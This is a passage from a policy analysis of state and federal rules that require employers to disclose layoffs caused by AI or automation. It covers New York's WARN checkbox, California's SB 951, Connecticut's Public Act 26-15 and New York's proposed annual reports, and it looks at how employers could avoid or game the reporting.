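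The result is even harder to accept because New York's question covers any "technological innovation or automation" that contributed to a layoff. An employer should tick the box for a robotic warehouse or a new accounting system as well as for AI. The blank boxes are all accurate only if no technology of any kind contributed to a layoff at any of more than 160 companies, so some employers almost certainly left out information the state wanted. When the Silicon Valley Leadership Group argued against California's bill, it overlooked that the technology need only have contributed. It told legislators that none of New York's notices attributed layoffs "solely" to AI, and took this as a sign that job losses are hard to trace to AI.

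### Evasion or confusion

It is much less clear that employers deliberately hid anything. They had a motive, but nobody appears to have shown that a particular employer publicly blamed AI for a layoff and then left AI out of the New York notice for that layoff.

Amazon's layoffs show how difficult such a case would be to prove. The unions supporting California's bill listed Amazon among the companies that had announced AI-related cuts in 2025. But when Amazon announced 16,000 further layoffs in January 2026, it said it needed to make decisions faster. A company that gives that reason publicly can leave the automation box on New York's form blank without contradicting itself.

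Employers could also have been unsure how to answer. Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, pointed out that the governor's proposal gave no guidance on how to present the information or what the state would do with it. Law firms have since differed on whether employers have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, while Hunton Andrews Kurth, in a National Law Review article, says employers may wonder whether it is optional. The regulation's clause on additional information supports the mandatory reading, but the department could settle the question by stating on the form whether an answer is required.

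Hunton also thinks employers may be unsure whether the question covers their use of AI, and whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs. The doubt about AI being the only reason seems overstated if the form uses the word "contributed". The doubt about which uses count is more serious, because companies connect AI to layoffs in several ways. The Assembly committee cites reports that Meta planned layoffs partly to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, and that Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to help pay for its own. In such cases AI is a reason for the layoffs even if it does none of the work those employees did, so careful lawyers might disagree about whether to tick the box.

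The form's design also makes a blank box hard to interpret. It could mean that the employer decided the answer was no, or that nobody considered the question. Requiring employers to choose yes or no would at least separate the two cases, and would make a false answer more deliberate. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks the box will have little effect until the state explains what counts as automation and whether employers must answer.

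Confusion and evasion also reinforce each other. An employer that is unsure what a question means will tend to pick the answer that causes it less trouble, which here is leaving the box blank. This seems a more likely explanation for most of the missing reports than outright lying. AI's small role in layoffs in 2025 probably explains much of the rest, but this explanation weakens with every month that employers elsewhere blame AI for a fifth of their cuts and New York receives no reports.

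### AI washing of layoffs

Challenger's count of AI layoffs may instead be too high, because it relies on the reasons employers give for job cuts. The count rises when companies engage in AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes, such as falling sales or overhiring.

The most direct evidence of exaggeration is the survey in which 59 percent of hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI. In the same survey, 55 percent of companies expected more layoffs in 2026, and 44 percent of those named AI as a top driver. But the managers who emphasized AI didn't necessarily invent the reason. A manager who cuts ten jobs, three of them because of AI, and talks only about AI has misled people about the other seven. The survey doesn't show how many jobs were cut because of AI and how many for other reasons, so nobody can use it to correct Challenger's total.

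Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that labor data don't support employers' claims. CFi.CN reports that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, although large companies that adopt it cut relatively more jobs and early-career workers suffer more.

National data are a poor test of AI washing. The job cuts attributed to AI in Challenger's count average about 13,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. Even if AI really caused all of those 13,000 cuts, they would barely show in national unemployment figures. The data do count against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but they can't show whether a particular company told the truth about its layoffs.

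A better test is whether a company can name the work that AI has taken over. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger and Lightcast, a labor market data firm, want employers' plans to name this work. If an insurer says AI now handles simple claims, an outsider can at least ask how many it processes without a person, whereas a statement that AI is making the company more efficient is too vague to check.

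New York's blank boxes would be stronger evidence of AI washing if a wrong answer clearly carried a penalty, or if somebody had compared what companies told investors and the state about the same layoffs. Companies may drop the story about AI once they have to put it on an official form because it was exaggerated, but the same company could easily exaggerate AI's role to investors and understate it to the state. The true number of AI layoffs in New York is probably above zero, and the true national number may be below Challenger's.

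### How to find out

New York already holds much of the information it would need to investigate. Its regulation requires employers to give the department the job title and work location of everyone they lay off. Researchers could check whether a company soon advertised the same jobs again, which would count against automation, or kept doing the same amount of work without filling them. They would also have to check whether contractors took over the work. If a bank lays off 50 customer service staff and an outside call center hires 50 people to answer its phones, AI hasn't replaced anyone.

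Matching the notices to companies' public statements about the same departments would help identify evasion. The labor department could also run an experiment, giving a random half of employers the current form and the other half a compulsory yes-or-no question with a definition and examples, including layoffs made to pay for AI. If the second group reported more automation, the current wording would explain at least some of the missing reports. If neither group reported any, the department could ask a sample of employers the same question in a confidential survey. Many yes answers would suggest evasion, while few would suggest that automation rarely caused layoffs.

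The experiment would need many filings. If each group had 80 employers and automation contributed to layoffs at 5 percent of them, honest answers to the clearer question would produce only about four reports. Inspecting a sample of employers' internal plans and software contracts from before the layoffs would be the most reliable method, but also the slowest and most intrusive.

### The same problem in New York City's hiring law

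New York City had already tried a rule that leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tool.

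The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if its score is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion people reached on other grounds. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Applicants can't check this because they can't see how the employer weighed the two.

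For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required disclosures at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or just under 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers did not conclude that the rest had broken the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or wasn't covered by it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". An unticked box on New York State's layoff form is ambiguous in the same way.

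The published audits also showed mostly favorable results. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the impact ratio is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. Almost every ratio in the audits was above 0.8, the level below which lawyers often see a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply, so the published audits can't show how biased hiring tools are in general. Voluntary or loosely enforced reports on automation could be just as unrepresentative if companies that retrained their staff filed them and companies that dismissed staff did not.

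The city did little to find out who was complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in about two years. Operators at the city's 311 helpline sent 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

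These potential violations were unproven, but they suggest that much of the apparent compliance came from a lack of scrutiny. The state labor department would have a harder time checking its layoff forms, because the reasons for a layoff are mostly in internal documents, whereas a hiring tool often leaves visible traces on a company's job application pages. Still, the department could start by asking employers that have publicly said AI replaced workers why they left the box blank.

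## California, Connecticut and the proposed annual reports

Connecticut and California have both put a version of New York's automation question into statute, and each avoids one fault of New York's form. In Connecticut, every employer that files a layoff notice must answer. California requires an answer only from employers that consider AI a substantial cause of the layoff, but they must describe the jobs and the technology in some detail. Neither state makes employers report jobs they stop filling. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would, and the governor has until the end of 2026 to decide on it.

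### What California requires

SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, adds to California's existing layoff law. That law requires establishments with at least 75 employees to give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days, close, or move most of their operations at least 100 miles.

Under the signed text of SB 951, an employer must include extra information in the notice if the layoff, closing or move is "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology that replaces or automates jobs. The employer must give the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to the technology, the functions it will take over, and the type of system. A sentence at the top must identify the notice as one of "technology displacement".

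All of this goes to the workers and local officials as well as to the Employment Development Department, the state agency that receives layoff notices. Laid-off workers in New York may never see what their employer told the state. A Californian claims handler who learns that software will now check simple claims can better judge whether to look for the same job elsewhere.

The department must publish a summary of the notices on its website, along with a statewide summary every quarter. Those summaries will depend heavily on what employers take "substantial part" to mean, because the law doesn't define it. An employer must decide whether AI was a substantial cause of the layoff as a whole before counting the individual jobs lost to it.

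Suppose a company lays off 100 people at one site, 20 because AI has taken over their work and 80 because sales have fallen. The company reports 20 jobs if a fifth counts as a substantial part, and none if it doesn't. Ten companies in the same position would add either 200 jobs or nothing to the quarterly summary, so a jump in the figures could reflect a change in legal advice rather than in automation.

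Unlike New York's form, the rule makes clear that the technology must be replacing or automating jobs, so layoffs that merely free up money for AI, as reported at Oracle, seem to fall outside it. But an employer that decides AI wasn't a substantial cause doesn't have to say so, which makes a notice that doesn't mention AI as ambiguous as a box left blank on New York's form.

It is also unclear what happens to an employer that gives notice on time but omits the details about AI. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay and risks a penalty of up to $500 a day. SB 951 did not amend the section that sets the daily penalty. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced it in July, that section penalizes a failure to notify the public bodies and doesn't mention incomplete notices. A court might treat a notice without the AI details as no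 notice, but the employer could argue that it had warned everyone in time. The state's labor commissioner can examine an employer's books during an investigation, which would help establish why the jobs were cut.

The law's requirement should apply from January 1, 2027, although some accounts give July 2027. The signed text has neither a start date nor an urgency clause, which would have put it into force at once, and California statutes without either normally take effect on January 1 of the following year. Employers therefore had three months after the signing to bring a layoff forward, rather than the nine that a July start would have given them. A layoff announced on January 1 with the minimum notice would take effect on March 2.

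### What the bill lost on the way

An early version of the bill, summarized by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, was much stronger. It required 90 days' notice if technology displaced 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever was less. A company with 80 workers would have had to give notice if technology displaced 20 of them. Under the signed law, the same company owes notice only if it lays off 50 or more people, closes or moves.

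By June 2026, the notice period had fallen to 60 days and the threshold had risen to 50 workers. The rest of the cuts came over the summer.

| | June 22 version | July 1 committee text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far AI must have caused the layoff | In whole | In whole or in substantial part | In whole or in substantial part |
| Name of the technology's maker or seller | Required | Required | Not required |
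| Notice of a permanent end to hiring | Required | Required | Replaced by a state report |
| First bid on other jobs | At employers with more than 100 workers | None | None |
| Public employers and independent contractors | Covered | Covered for hiring notices only | Not covered |

The hiring notice was probably the most important loss. The unions supporting the bill pointed to Salesforce, a software company that laid off 4,000 customer support staff and stopped hiring lawyers and software engineers while saying that AI did up to half of its work. California's law could cover such layoffs if enough of them happened at one Californian site, but it would not require a company to report a hiring freeze.

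In place of the notice, the Employment Development Department must report to the legislature by January 1, 2028, on how AI is affecting hiring. The law lists four possible subjects: recommendations for a hiring notice, trends in demand for occupations exposed to AI, businesses' use of AI, and existing research. The report needs to cover only "one or more" of them, so the department could submit a literature review without saying whether employers should file hiring notices.

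The law still defines a technological cessation in hiring, and the definition is broader than it was in July because AI now need only be a partial cause. But the definition applies only to the state's report, and employers don't have to file anything. The department will have to study hiring from other sources, such as job advertisements, which can show that openings for an occupation have become scarce, but not which employers have permanently stopped hiring or why. The provision expires at the start of 2029.

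Naming the vendor would have let outsiders follow a product from one employer to the next. If several insurers had attributed layoffs to the same claims software, claims handlers at other insurers that had just bought it would have had an early warning. They can learn far less from a notice that lists the type of system as "generative AI".

The right of first bid was the main benefit the bill offered displaced workers besides information. A group of public employers led by the Rural County Representatives of California objected that it would conflict with civil service examinations, seniority rules and union contracts. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group warned that companies could face lawsuits if they had to apply one set of priorities to workers displaced by AI and another to everyone else.

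A better argument against the right of first bid, which neither group made, is that if workers gain rights only when AI causes a layoff, employers have a reason to give some other cause, as they do in Germany and Canada. Dropping the right probably gave employers less reason to misreport, but it left the workers it would have helped without that protection.

### The arguments for and against

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued mainly that the state lacked data. Its coalition cited Challenger's count of nearly 72,000 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023, including 55,000 in 2025, and called the bill a "small, but crucial first step". California's notices will be based on employers' own explanations, as Challenger's count is. But a notice that names the functions being automated gives an investigator a specific claim to check, which a press release about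 efficiency usually doesn't.

The California Chamber of Commerce, leading a coalition of trade associations, replied that the state was already working on the problem. Newsom had issued an executive order in May 2026 directing the state's labor agency to recommend changes to the layoff law. The Chamber argued that SB 951 would preempt that review with "sweeping new statutory mandates".

The order also gave the Employment Development Department 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector, using unemployment insurance data. The dashboard is a poor substitute for asking employers, because unemployment claims show who lost a job and in which industry, but not whether AI took over the work. They also don't capture jobs left unfilled when someone retires.

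The Chamber's point about timing was stronger for the hiring notice, because the state had no existing form or legal test to build on. The legislature eventually ordered a study of that notice first. The point was weaker for layoffs, because SB 951 adds a few lines to a notice employers must already send.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also objected that the June version was unfair, because it would have imposed extra duties on a company that replaced 50 people with AI compared with one that cut 50 jobs to save money. Most of that difference disappeared when the bill's author agreed to move the requirement into the existing layoff law. An employer still has to write more when AI is the cause, but an employer automating a job almost certainly knows already which of the job's functions the technology will perform.

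The public cost is harder to judge because the July committee analysis does not estimate it. The bill's official digest marks it for review by the fiscal committees, which consider bills that could cost the state money. The bill contains no appropriation, so the Employment Development Department must produce the summaries and the hiring report without new money from it. The Assembly passed the final version 56 to 15, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 10.

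### Connecticut's single question

Connecticut's rule is a small part of Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which the governor signed on May 27, 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The rest of the 74-page law covers subjects such as chatbots, AI developers and hiring software.

Connecticut's provision on layoffs took effect on October 1. An employer that issues a WARN notice must also tell the state labor department if the job losses are "related to" its use of AI or to another technological change (Law and the Workplace, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026).

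Connecticut employers must answer even if the answer is no. National Law Review stresses that the duty applies whenever a layoff or closing triggers a federal notice. Omitting the answer is therefore a breach, whereas a blank box in New York could mean no.

"Related to" is also a looser test than California's. National Law Review interprets it as covering any layoff in which technology was a contributing factor. A company that cuts its marketing staff to pay for AI, or one that installs warehouse robots, would at least have to think about how to answer.

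But the answer doesn't show how many of the layoffs AI caused. The company that lays off 100 people, 20 of them because of AI, would answer yes in Connecticut, just as it would if AI accounted for all 100. If a researcher added up all the jobs in ten such companies' notices, the total would be 1,000, five times the number lost to AI. The same ten companies could add nothing to California's total if they decided that a fifth was not a substantial part. Differences between the two states' figures would therefore reflect the wording of their laws more than the effects of AI.

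Connecticut's rule also depends on the federal thresholds, so it usually applies only to employers with at least 100 employees. Employers must give their answer to the labor department, but they don't have to share it with the workers. The federal penalties are for failing to give notice and don't clearly cover a false answer about AI.

The same act's rules on hiring software treat missing information more carefully. From October 2027, employers that use such software in decisions to hire, promote or dismiss people must tell those people about it. A company may withhold trade secrets, but it must say that it has done so and why. A similar clause in a layoff rule would let employers protect sensitive details while ensuring that readers knew when something had been withheld.

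No Connecticut notice naming AI appears to have become public in the rule's first two months, but this doesn't mean much yet. If the state had received ten notices and technology had contributed to 5 percent of layoffs, there would still be about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that every employer could honestly answer no.

### New York's proposed yearly reports

New York's bill, S8706-B, would set a fixed date for disclosure instead of tying it to layoffs. Its sponsors call it the AI Labor Information Act, and the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country.

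The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business operating in the state that employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. By March 1 each year, it would have to give the state labor department three estimates for the previous calendar year:

- how many employees it displaced, or gave fewer hours, because of AI
- how many it hired, or gave more hours, because of AI
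- how many previously filled positions it decided not to fill because of AI

It would also have to describe what it uses AI for, how often and for how long, how people oversee it, and how it protects sensitive personal data.

This bill is the only one of the three state measures that would count jobs lost through attrition. If a bank replaced 60 retiring tellers with software, it would have to report 60 unfilled positions. The bill covers only positions that someone used to hold, so an insurer that grew by half and would have hired 30 more claims handlers without AI would not have to report those 30.

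AI need only be a cause "in full or in part". Suppose the bank left those 60 jobs empty mainly because profits had fallen, but its managers also expected AI to absorb some of the work. All 60 would arguably count, though perhaps none would if AI had to be a substantial cause. The low threshold makes it harder for an employer to justify reporting zero, but the statewide total would overstate how many jobs AI had eliminated by itself.

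The estimates would be hard to interpret for other reasons too. A company that dismissed 100 people and one that cut 100 people's hours by two a week would report the same number, even though the lost hours equal only five full-time jobs. The bill also doesn't limit the estimates to workers in New York. A national retailer might report its job losses across the country while a competitor reported only those in the state.

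The labor department could fix much of this, since the bill has it design the forms and lets it add questions. It could ask companies to report dismissals separately from cuts in hours, and to count only New York jobs. A breakdown by occupation would be the most useful addition for workers deciding whether to retrain.

By June 29, 120 days after the deadline, the department would have to publish a report with totals by sector, location and size of business. It wouldn't have to publish each company's filing. The bill would therefore put much less public pressure on individual companies than Britain's pay-gap law does, though companies might answer more candidly if they didn't expect the press to publish their figures.

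The reports would also cover only job losses that had already happened, so a company would never have to disclose a plan to replace people with AI before carrying it out. If someone lost a job to AI in January 2027, the employer would report it by March 2028, and it would appear in a public total by the end of June, nearly 18 months after the event. That could help the state plan training programs, but it would come too late to help the person who lost the job.

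### What ignoring the deadline would cost

A business that didn't report would face a penalty of up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year. That full-year maximum is nearly 4 percent of payroll for a company with 60 employees earning $80,000 each, but about 0.01 percent for one with 20,000 employees on the same pay.

Few companies would pay close to that amount. Once the department notified a business of a violation, the business would have 90 days to correct it. If it did so to the commissioner's satisfaction, the commissioner would have to waive or reduce the penalty.

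Suppose a company misses the March 1 deadline and the department notifies it on June 1. The company files on August 30, the last day allowed. It is 182 days late and could have owed up to $91,000, but it may now owe nothing. The department's own report was due two months earlier, so the department has had to do without the company's figures.

The bill doesn't limit this second chance to first offenses, so the company could do the same every year. The penalty seriously threatens only employers that keep ignoring the department after it writes to them. Because the bill requires estimates, it would also be difficult to punish a company for filing a low one.

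### Whether the bill will become law

The Assembly passed the bill by 102 votes to 38 and the Senate by 38 to 22, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). In June, the Senate substituted the Assembly's version, A9581-B, so that is the bill number to look for in any announcement. Governor Hochul had not acted on the bill by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that lawmakers were urging her to move quickly.

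Governor Hochul doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed the bill by early December. She has until the end of the year and can negotiate changes with lawmakers in return for signing, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). If she does nothing, the bill dies by pocket veto. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that an earlier AI bill would have died the same way if she had let the year run out.

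Her record on other bills is mixed. She signed that earlier bill after using nearly all the time available. But in November 2026 she finished work on a batch of 61 bills and vetoed 21 of them (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). One of the 21 would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output might be wrong.

*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Hochul's objection to the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She could raise the same objection to a bill that requires identical reports from a firm with 51 employees and a global bank. Her other concern, that the warnings might violate free-speech protections for artistic work, has little bearing on a business's employment figures.

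Timing may be the best reason for her to seek changes. The bill would take effect immediately, so if she signed it unchanged in December, the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027. The labor department would have less than three months to design a form, and employers would have to estimate AI's effects during 2026, when few had reason to keep such records.

### The federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would collect similar figures nationally, with companies and federal agencies reporting to the Department of Labor every quarter instead of once a year. The bill also covers retraining, which none of the state measures requires employers to count. Those figures would help show whether companies were moving people into other work or just dismissing them.

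Quarterly reports would reveal a surge in automation much sooner than New York's would. But employers, who can barely measure automation once a year, would have to estimate it four times, and small changes from one quarter to the next would mean little.

A national rule would give complete coverage but, like the federal WARN Act, would leave researchers few unaffected employers for comparison.

The bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

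### When there will be results

None of these measures has produced outcome data yet, and the first figures will show only whether employers disclose. California's first quarterly summary should cover January to March 2027. Connecticut will have a full year of answers by October 2027. If New York's bill becomes law unchanged, the state's first report will be due on June 29, 2027, but nobody could look for a trend until the second report a year later.

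Finding out whether companies deploy AI differently will take longer. In California, researchers could compare establishments just above and just below the 75-employee threshold. The older layoff law already applied at that size, so they would have to test whether the difference between the two groups changed after January 2027. They would also need a baseline of AI use, which somebody would have to start collecting now. New York's 50-employee threshold would allow a similar comparison among companies that aren't publicly traded.

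The next useful evidence on workers will probably come from the 2028 Displaced Worker Survey, the first to include people laid off under California's new rule. Any benefit is likely to be small. The rule doesn't lengthen notice or extend it to more workers, so it can help only people who make better choices because they know AI caused their layoff. The federal WARN Act took about three years to show any clear effect, so finding little or no benefit in 2028 wouldn't rule out a larger one later.

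| | California, SB 951 | Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | New York, S8706-B (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A layoff of 50 or more, a closing or a distant move | A layoff or closing that requires federal notice | March 1 each year |
| Causation standard | In whole or in substantial part | "Related to" AI or other technological change | In full or in part |
| Recipient | Workers, the state and local officials | State labor department | State labor department |
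| Unfilled jobs | Not reported; one state study | Not reported | Reported if previously filled |
| Penalty | Back pay and up to $500 a day for giving no notice | Federal remedies for giving no notice | Up to $500 a day, with 90 days to put it right |
| First figures | Spring 2027 | Answers since October 2026 | June 2027, if signed unchanged |

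## How a rule on planned AI substitution could be gamed

A company can replace more than half of a department with AI without owing a report under the WARN Act or any of the three new state rules. Suppose a company employs 2,000 people, 300 of them in a call center. Over 18 months, AI agents take over so many calls that 120 people can handle the rest. The company stops hiring, lets people leave and ends its contracts with a staffing agency, but it lays nobody off.

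It is unusually easy to tell when AI has caused job losses in call centers, though critics of disclosure rules often argue that nobody can identify which losses AI caused. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, doubts that New York's reporting bill can produce reliable data, but in National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), he makes an exception for "clear cases such as replacing customer support agents with chatbots". If a rule misses call center job losses, it therefore has a flaw other than the difficulty of identifying their cause.

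### A call center that shrinks without a layoff

The call center has 220 employees and 80 agency workers, who together handle 150,000 calls a month, or 500 each. The AI agents go live in January 2027. About a third of the employees leave in a year, and the company replaces none of them. It ends half of the agency contracts in June and the rest in December.

| Date | Employees | Agency workers | Calls a month that AI handles |
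|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | 220 | 80 | 0 |
| End of June 2027 | 180 | 40 | 40,000 |
| End of December 2027 | 147 | 0 | 76,500 |
| End of June 2028 | 120 | 0 | 90,000 |

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on staff turnover. If only 15 percent of employees left each year, getting from 220 to 120 would take nearly four years. Replacing people quietly is therefore easiest in jobs with high turnover.

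### What the company would have to report

The answer depends on where the call center is.

| Rule | Must the company report? | What it would say | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act, Connecticut's question, New York's layoff form | No | Nothing | Nobody |
| California, SB 951 | Almost certainly not | Nothing | Nobody |
| New York, S8706-B (not yet law) | Yes, in March 2028 and March 2029 | About 73 unfilled positions for 2027 and 27 for 2028 | State labor department |
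| Canada's federal Code, with a union | Perhaps, 120 days ahead | The technology, its start date, and roughly how many employees it affects and how | The union |
| Germany, with a works council | Yes, at the planning stage | The plan for AI, future staffing and the effects on employees | The works council |

In California, a union could argue that the call center had closed, because the state's layoff law covers the "substantial cessation" of operations at an establishment, which can be part of a larger facility. The company would reply that the center still takes 150,000 calls a month. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company would have owed notice if it had moved the center to another country, however few people were affected. California has no such rule for moving the calls to software.

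The hiring notice that California dropped would have applied here, but it might have revealed little. Under the July draft, companies would have reported the number of unfilled positions that someone had occupied during the previous quarter. A company that filed once, at the end of March 2027, would have reported about 21 of the 180 positions it eventually left unfilled. It could also have called its hiring stop a pause, since the draft covered only permanent stops.

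New York's bill would produce a figure closer to the true number. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* notes that the bill would apply to most multistate employers with operations in New York. It is unclear whether the bill counts the 80 agency positions, so the figure for 2027 could be 73 or 153. The company could also say it had displaced no employees, since everyone who left had resigned. The state's first report to include these jobs would be due on June 29, 2028, a day before the call center reached its final size.

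In Canada, the company could argue that the change didn't affect a significant number of employees. If the union contract covers 1,500 people, the 100 positions lost through attrition are less than 7 percent of them, and the federal board once ruled that 4 percent wasn't significant. The German works council would learn the most. Call center software usually records what each person does, so the council could probably use its stronger rights over monitoring technology to delay the system. But the public would learn nothing under either country's rule.

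### How a company could avoid saying more

Attrition hides 100 of the 180 lost jobs. Burns (2026), in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, warns that attrition and reduced hiring may not trigger California's law even when they add up to a large displacement of workers. The agency contracts hide the other 80, because those workers are on another employer's payroll. Similarly, US manufacturers began to get production workers from staffing firms in the 1990s, and official figures counted those workers under "employment services". This obscured how many factory jobs had gone, according to Legis1's (2026) summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

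A company that wanted to move faster could split layoffs into batches to stay below the thresholds. A rule on shrinking occupations would need a threshold too. If employers had to report when an occupation lost 25 percent of its workers within a year, including agency staff, the call center would reach the threshold at the end of June 2027. It could avoid reporting by shrinking 24 percent a year, but it would take more than three years to get down to 120 people. Supporters who want slower automation might consider that delay a success.

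Naming another cause is even easier, because a company can nearly always find one, such as weak sales or a better website. It may also fear that an honest answer could one day lead to a tax. State Senator Michelle Hinchey's first version of the New York bill, in 2025, would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. She told National Law Review that she removed the tax because nobody had a clear enough answer about where the money would go.

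Companies can also admit to using AI in terms too vague for an outsider to check. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Its headcount had fallen by about 21,000 in a year. Investors can't tell from Oracle's statement whether AI accounted for 500 of those jobs or 15,000, or which occupations lost them. The call center's owner could write much the same thing, and it would resemble the boilerplate in many human capital disclosures.

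A rule that covers only plans gives managers a reason not to write one down. They could call the AI agents a pilot, set no target for staff numbers, and decide each month whether to fill the latest vacancies. No document would mention cutting staff from 300 to 120. Some managers would do this honestly, because they don't yet know how well the software works. An inspector would struggle to tell them from managers who had settled on 120 at the start.

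The company could also exaggerate AI's role. It might tell investors that AI replaced 180 people when the company had cut 60 of those jobs because it discontinued a product. In June 2026, Gallup found that only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, according to National Law Review, whereas employers attributed about a fifth of the cuts they announced this year to AI. Workers may not know why they lost their jobs, so the gap doesn't prove that employers exaggerate. But a rule that relies on employers' explanations could lead to overstating AI's effects as easily as understating them.

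### Designs that are harder to game

No single design prevents all of this. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each would help.

| Design | Thresholds | Another cause | Attrition and contractors | Vague wording | Late decisions | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on deployment | Some | A lot | A lot | Little | A lot | Little |
| Yearly headcount and workload by occupation | A lot | A lot | A lot | A lot | Some | A lot |
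| Confidential reports | Little | Some | Little | Some | Little | A lot |
| Checks against wage records | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little | Some |
| Penalties for false reports | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Right to consultation | Little | Little | Some | A lot | Some | Some |

#### Reporting what the software does

A deployment trigger would require an employer to report once AI handled a set share of an occupation's work without a person, whether or not any jobs had been cut. If that share were 10 percent, the call center would have to file around mid-May 2027, when AI reached 15,000 calls a month. Only 30 of the 180 jobs would have gone by then, so the report could still warn people about the other 150.

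If the rule applies when software does work without a person, a company could avoid it by having someone click to approve each of the AI's answers. The rule could also produce many useless reports, since phone menus and spam filters already work without a person. A narrower definition would reduce the paperwork but give lawyers more grounds to dispute whether the rule applies.

An earlier trigger would be the day the company signs a contract for the software. That date is hard to dispute, and the contract may state how many calls the supplier expects to handle. But this trigger would miss tools a company builds itself, and many companies buy AI by subscription with no fixed volume.

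#### Counting people and work

Yearly counts by occupation would show the change most clearly. The company would report 300 people in the call center at the start of 2027 and 147 at the end, with 150,000 calls a month throughout, so it couldn't plausibly blame falling demand. It also wouldn't have to divide the lost jobs between the AI agents and a better website, a split that may be impossible to make accurately.

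Counts would also expose exaggeration. If AI had really replaced 180 people who each took 500 calls a month, it should be handling about 90,000 calls a month. If it handled only 30,000, it would be doing the work of about 60 people. This test is rough because AI would probably get the easier calls, but it should still catch a claim that is three times too high.

The paperwork needn't be expensive. If an analyst on $80,000 a year spent two weeks on it, the company would pay about $3,000, though companies with inconsistent job titles would pay more. Trade secrecy is a better objection, because a rival could use the call figures to work out how well the company's AI performs. The company could give its staff the headcount and send the workload figures only to a government agency, which would publish totals for each occupation.

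#### Reporting in confidence

Confidential reports give employers less reason to hide AI's role from their staff or exaggerate it to investors. The United States tried something similar with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Mass Layoff Statistics program. State agencies contacted an employer when at least 50 of its former workers filed new unemployment claims within five weeks. If the job losses lasted more than 30 days, the agencies asked the employer for the reason. The Bureau promised employers in *Why Should I Participate in this Interview?* that it would never release anything that could identify them. The program ended with the federal spending cuts of 2013.

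The trigger was well designed because an employer couldn't avoid it by failing to file a notice. But it wouldn't have covered the call center, where the employees resigned and the agency workers left in groups of 40.

Confidentiality didn't make employers' explanations complete, either. In the early 2000s, employers in the program attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad, while later research linked Chinese imports to about 76,000 lost manufacturing jobs a year. These figures measure different things, so Legis1 goes too far in treating the gap as a sign that employers report too little. A factory that closes after losing its customers to a Chinese rival hasn't moved any work abroad, so its owner could answer honestly and the lost jobs still wouldn't count toward the 11,000. Similarly, if our company used AI to offer a cheaper service and drove a competitor out of business,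 the competitor would report that it lost customers, not that it replaced workers with AI.

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd proposed a voluntary version, the Workforce Transparency Act, in April 2026. Companies would submit combined, anonymized workforce data and leave out certain sensitive business data, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised this approach in a statement published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Because companies could opt out, the data could be as unrepresentative as New York City's published audits of hiring tools. Depending on how officials define sensitive data, the bill could also exclude the plans that a disclosure rule is meant to reveal.

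#### Checking reports against wage records

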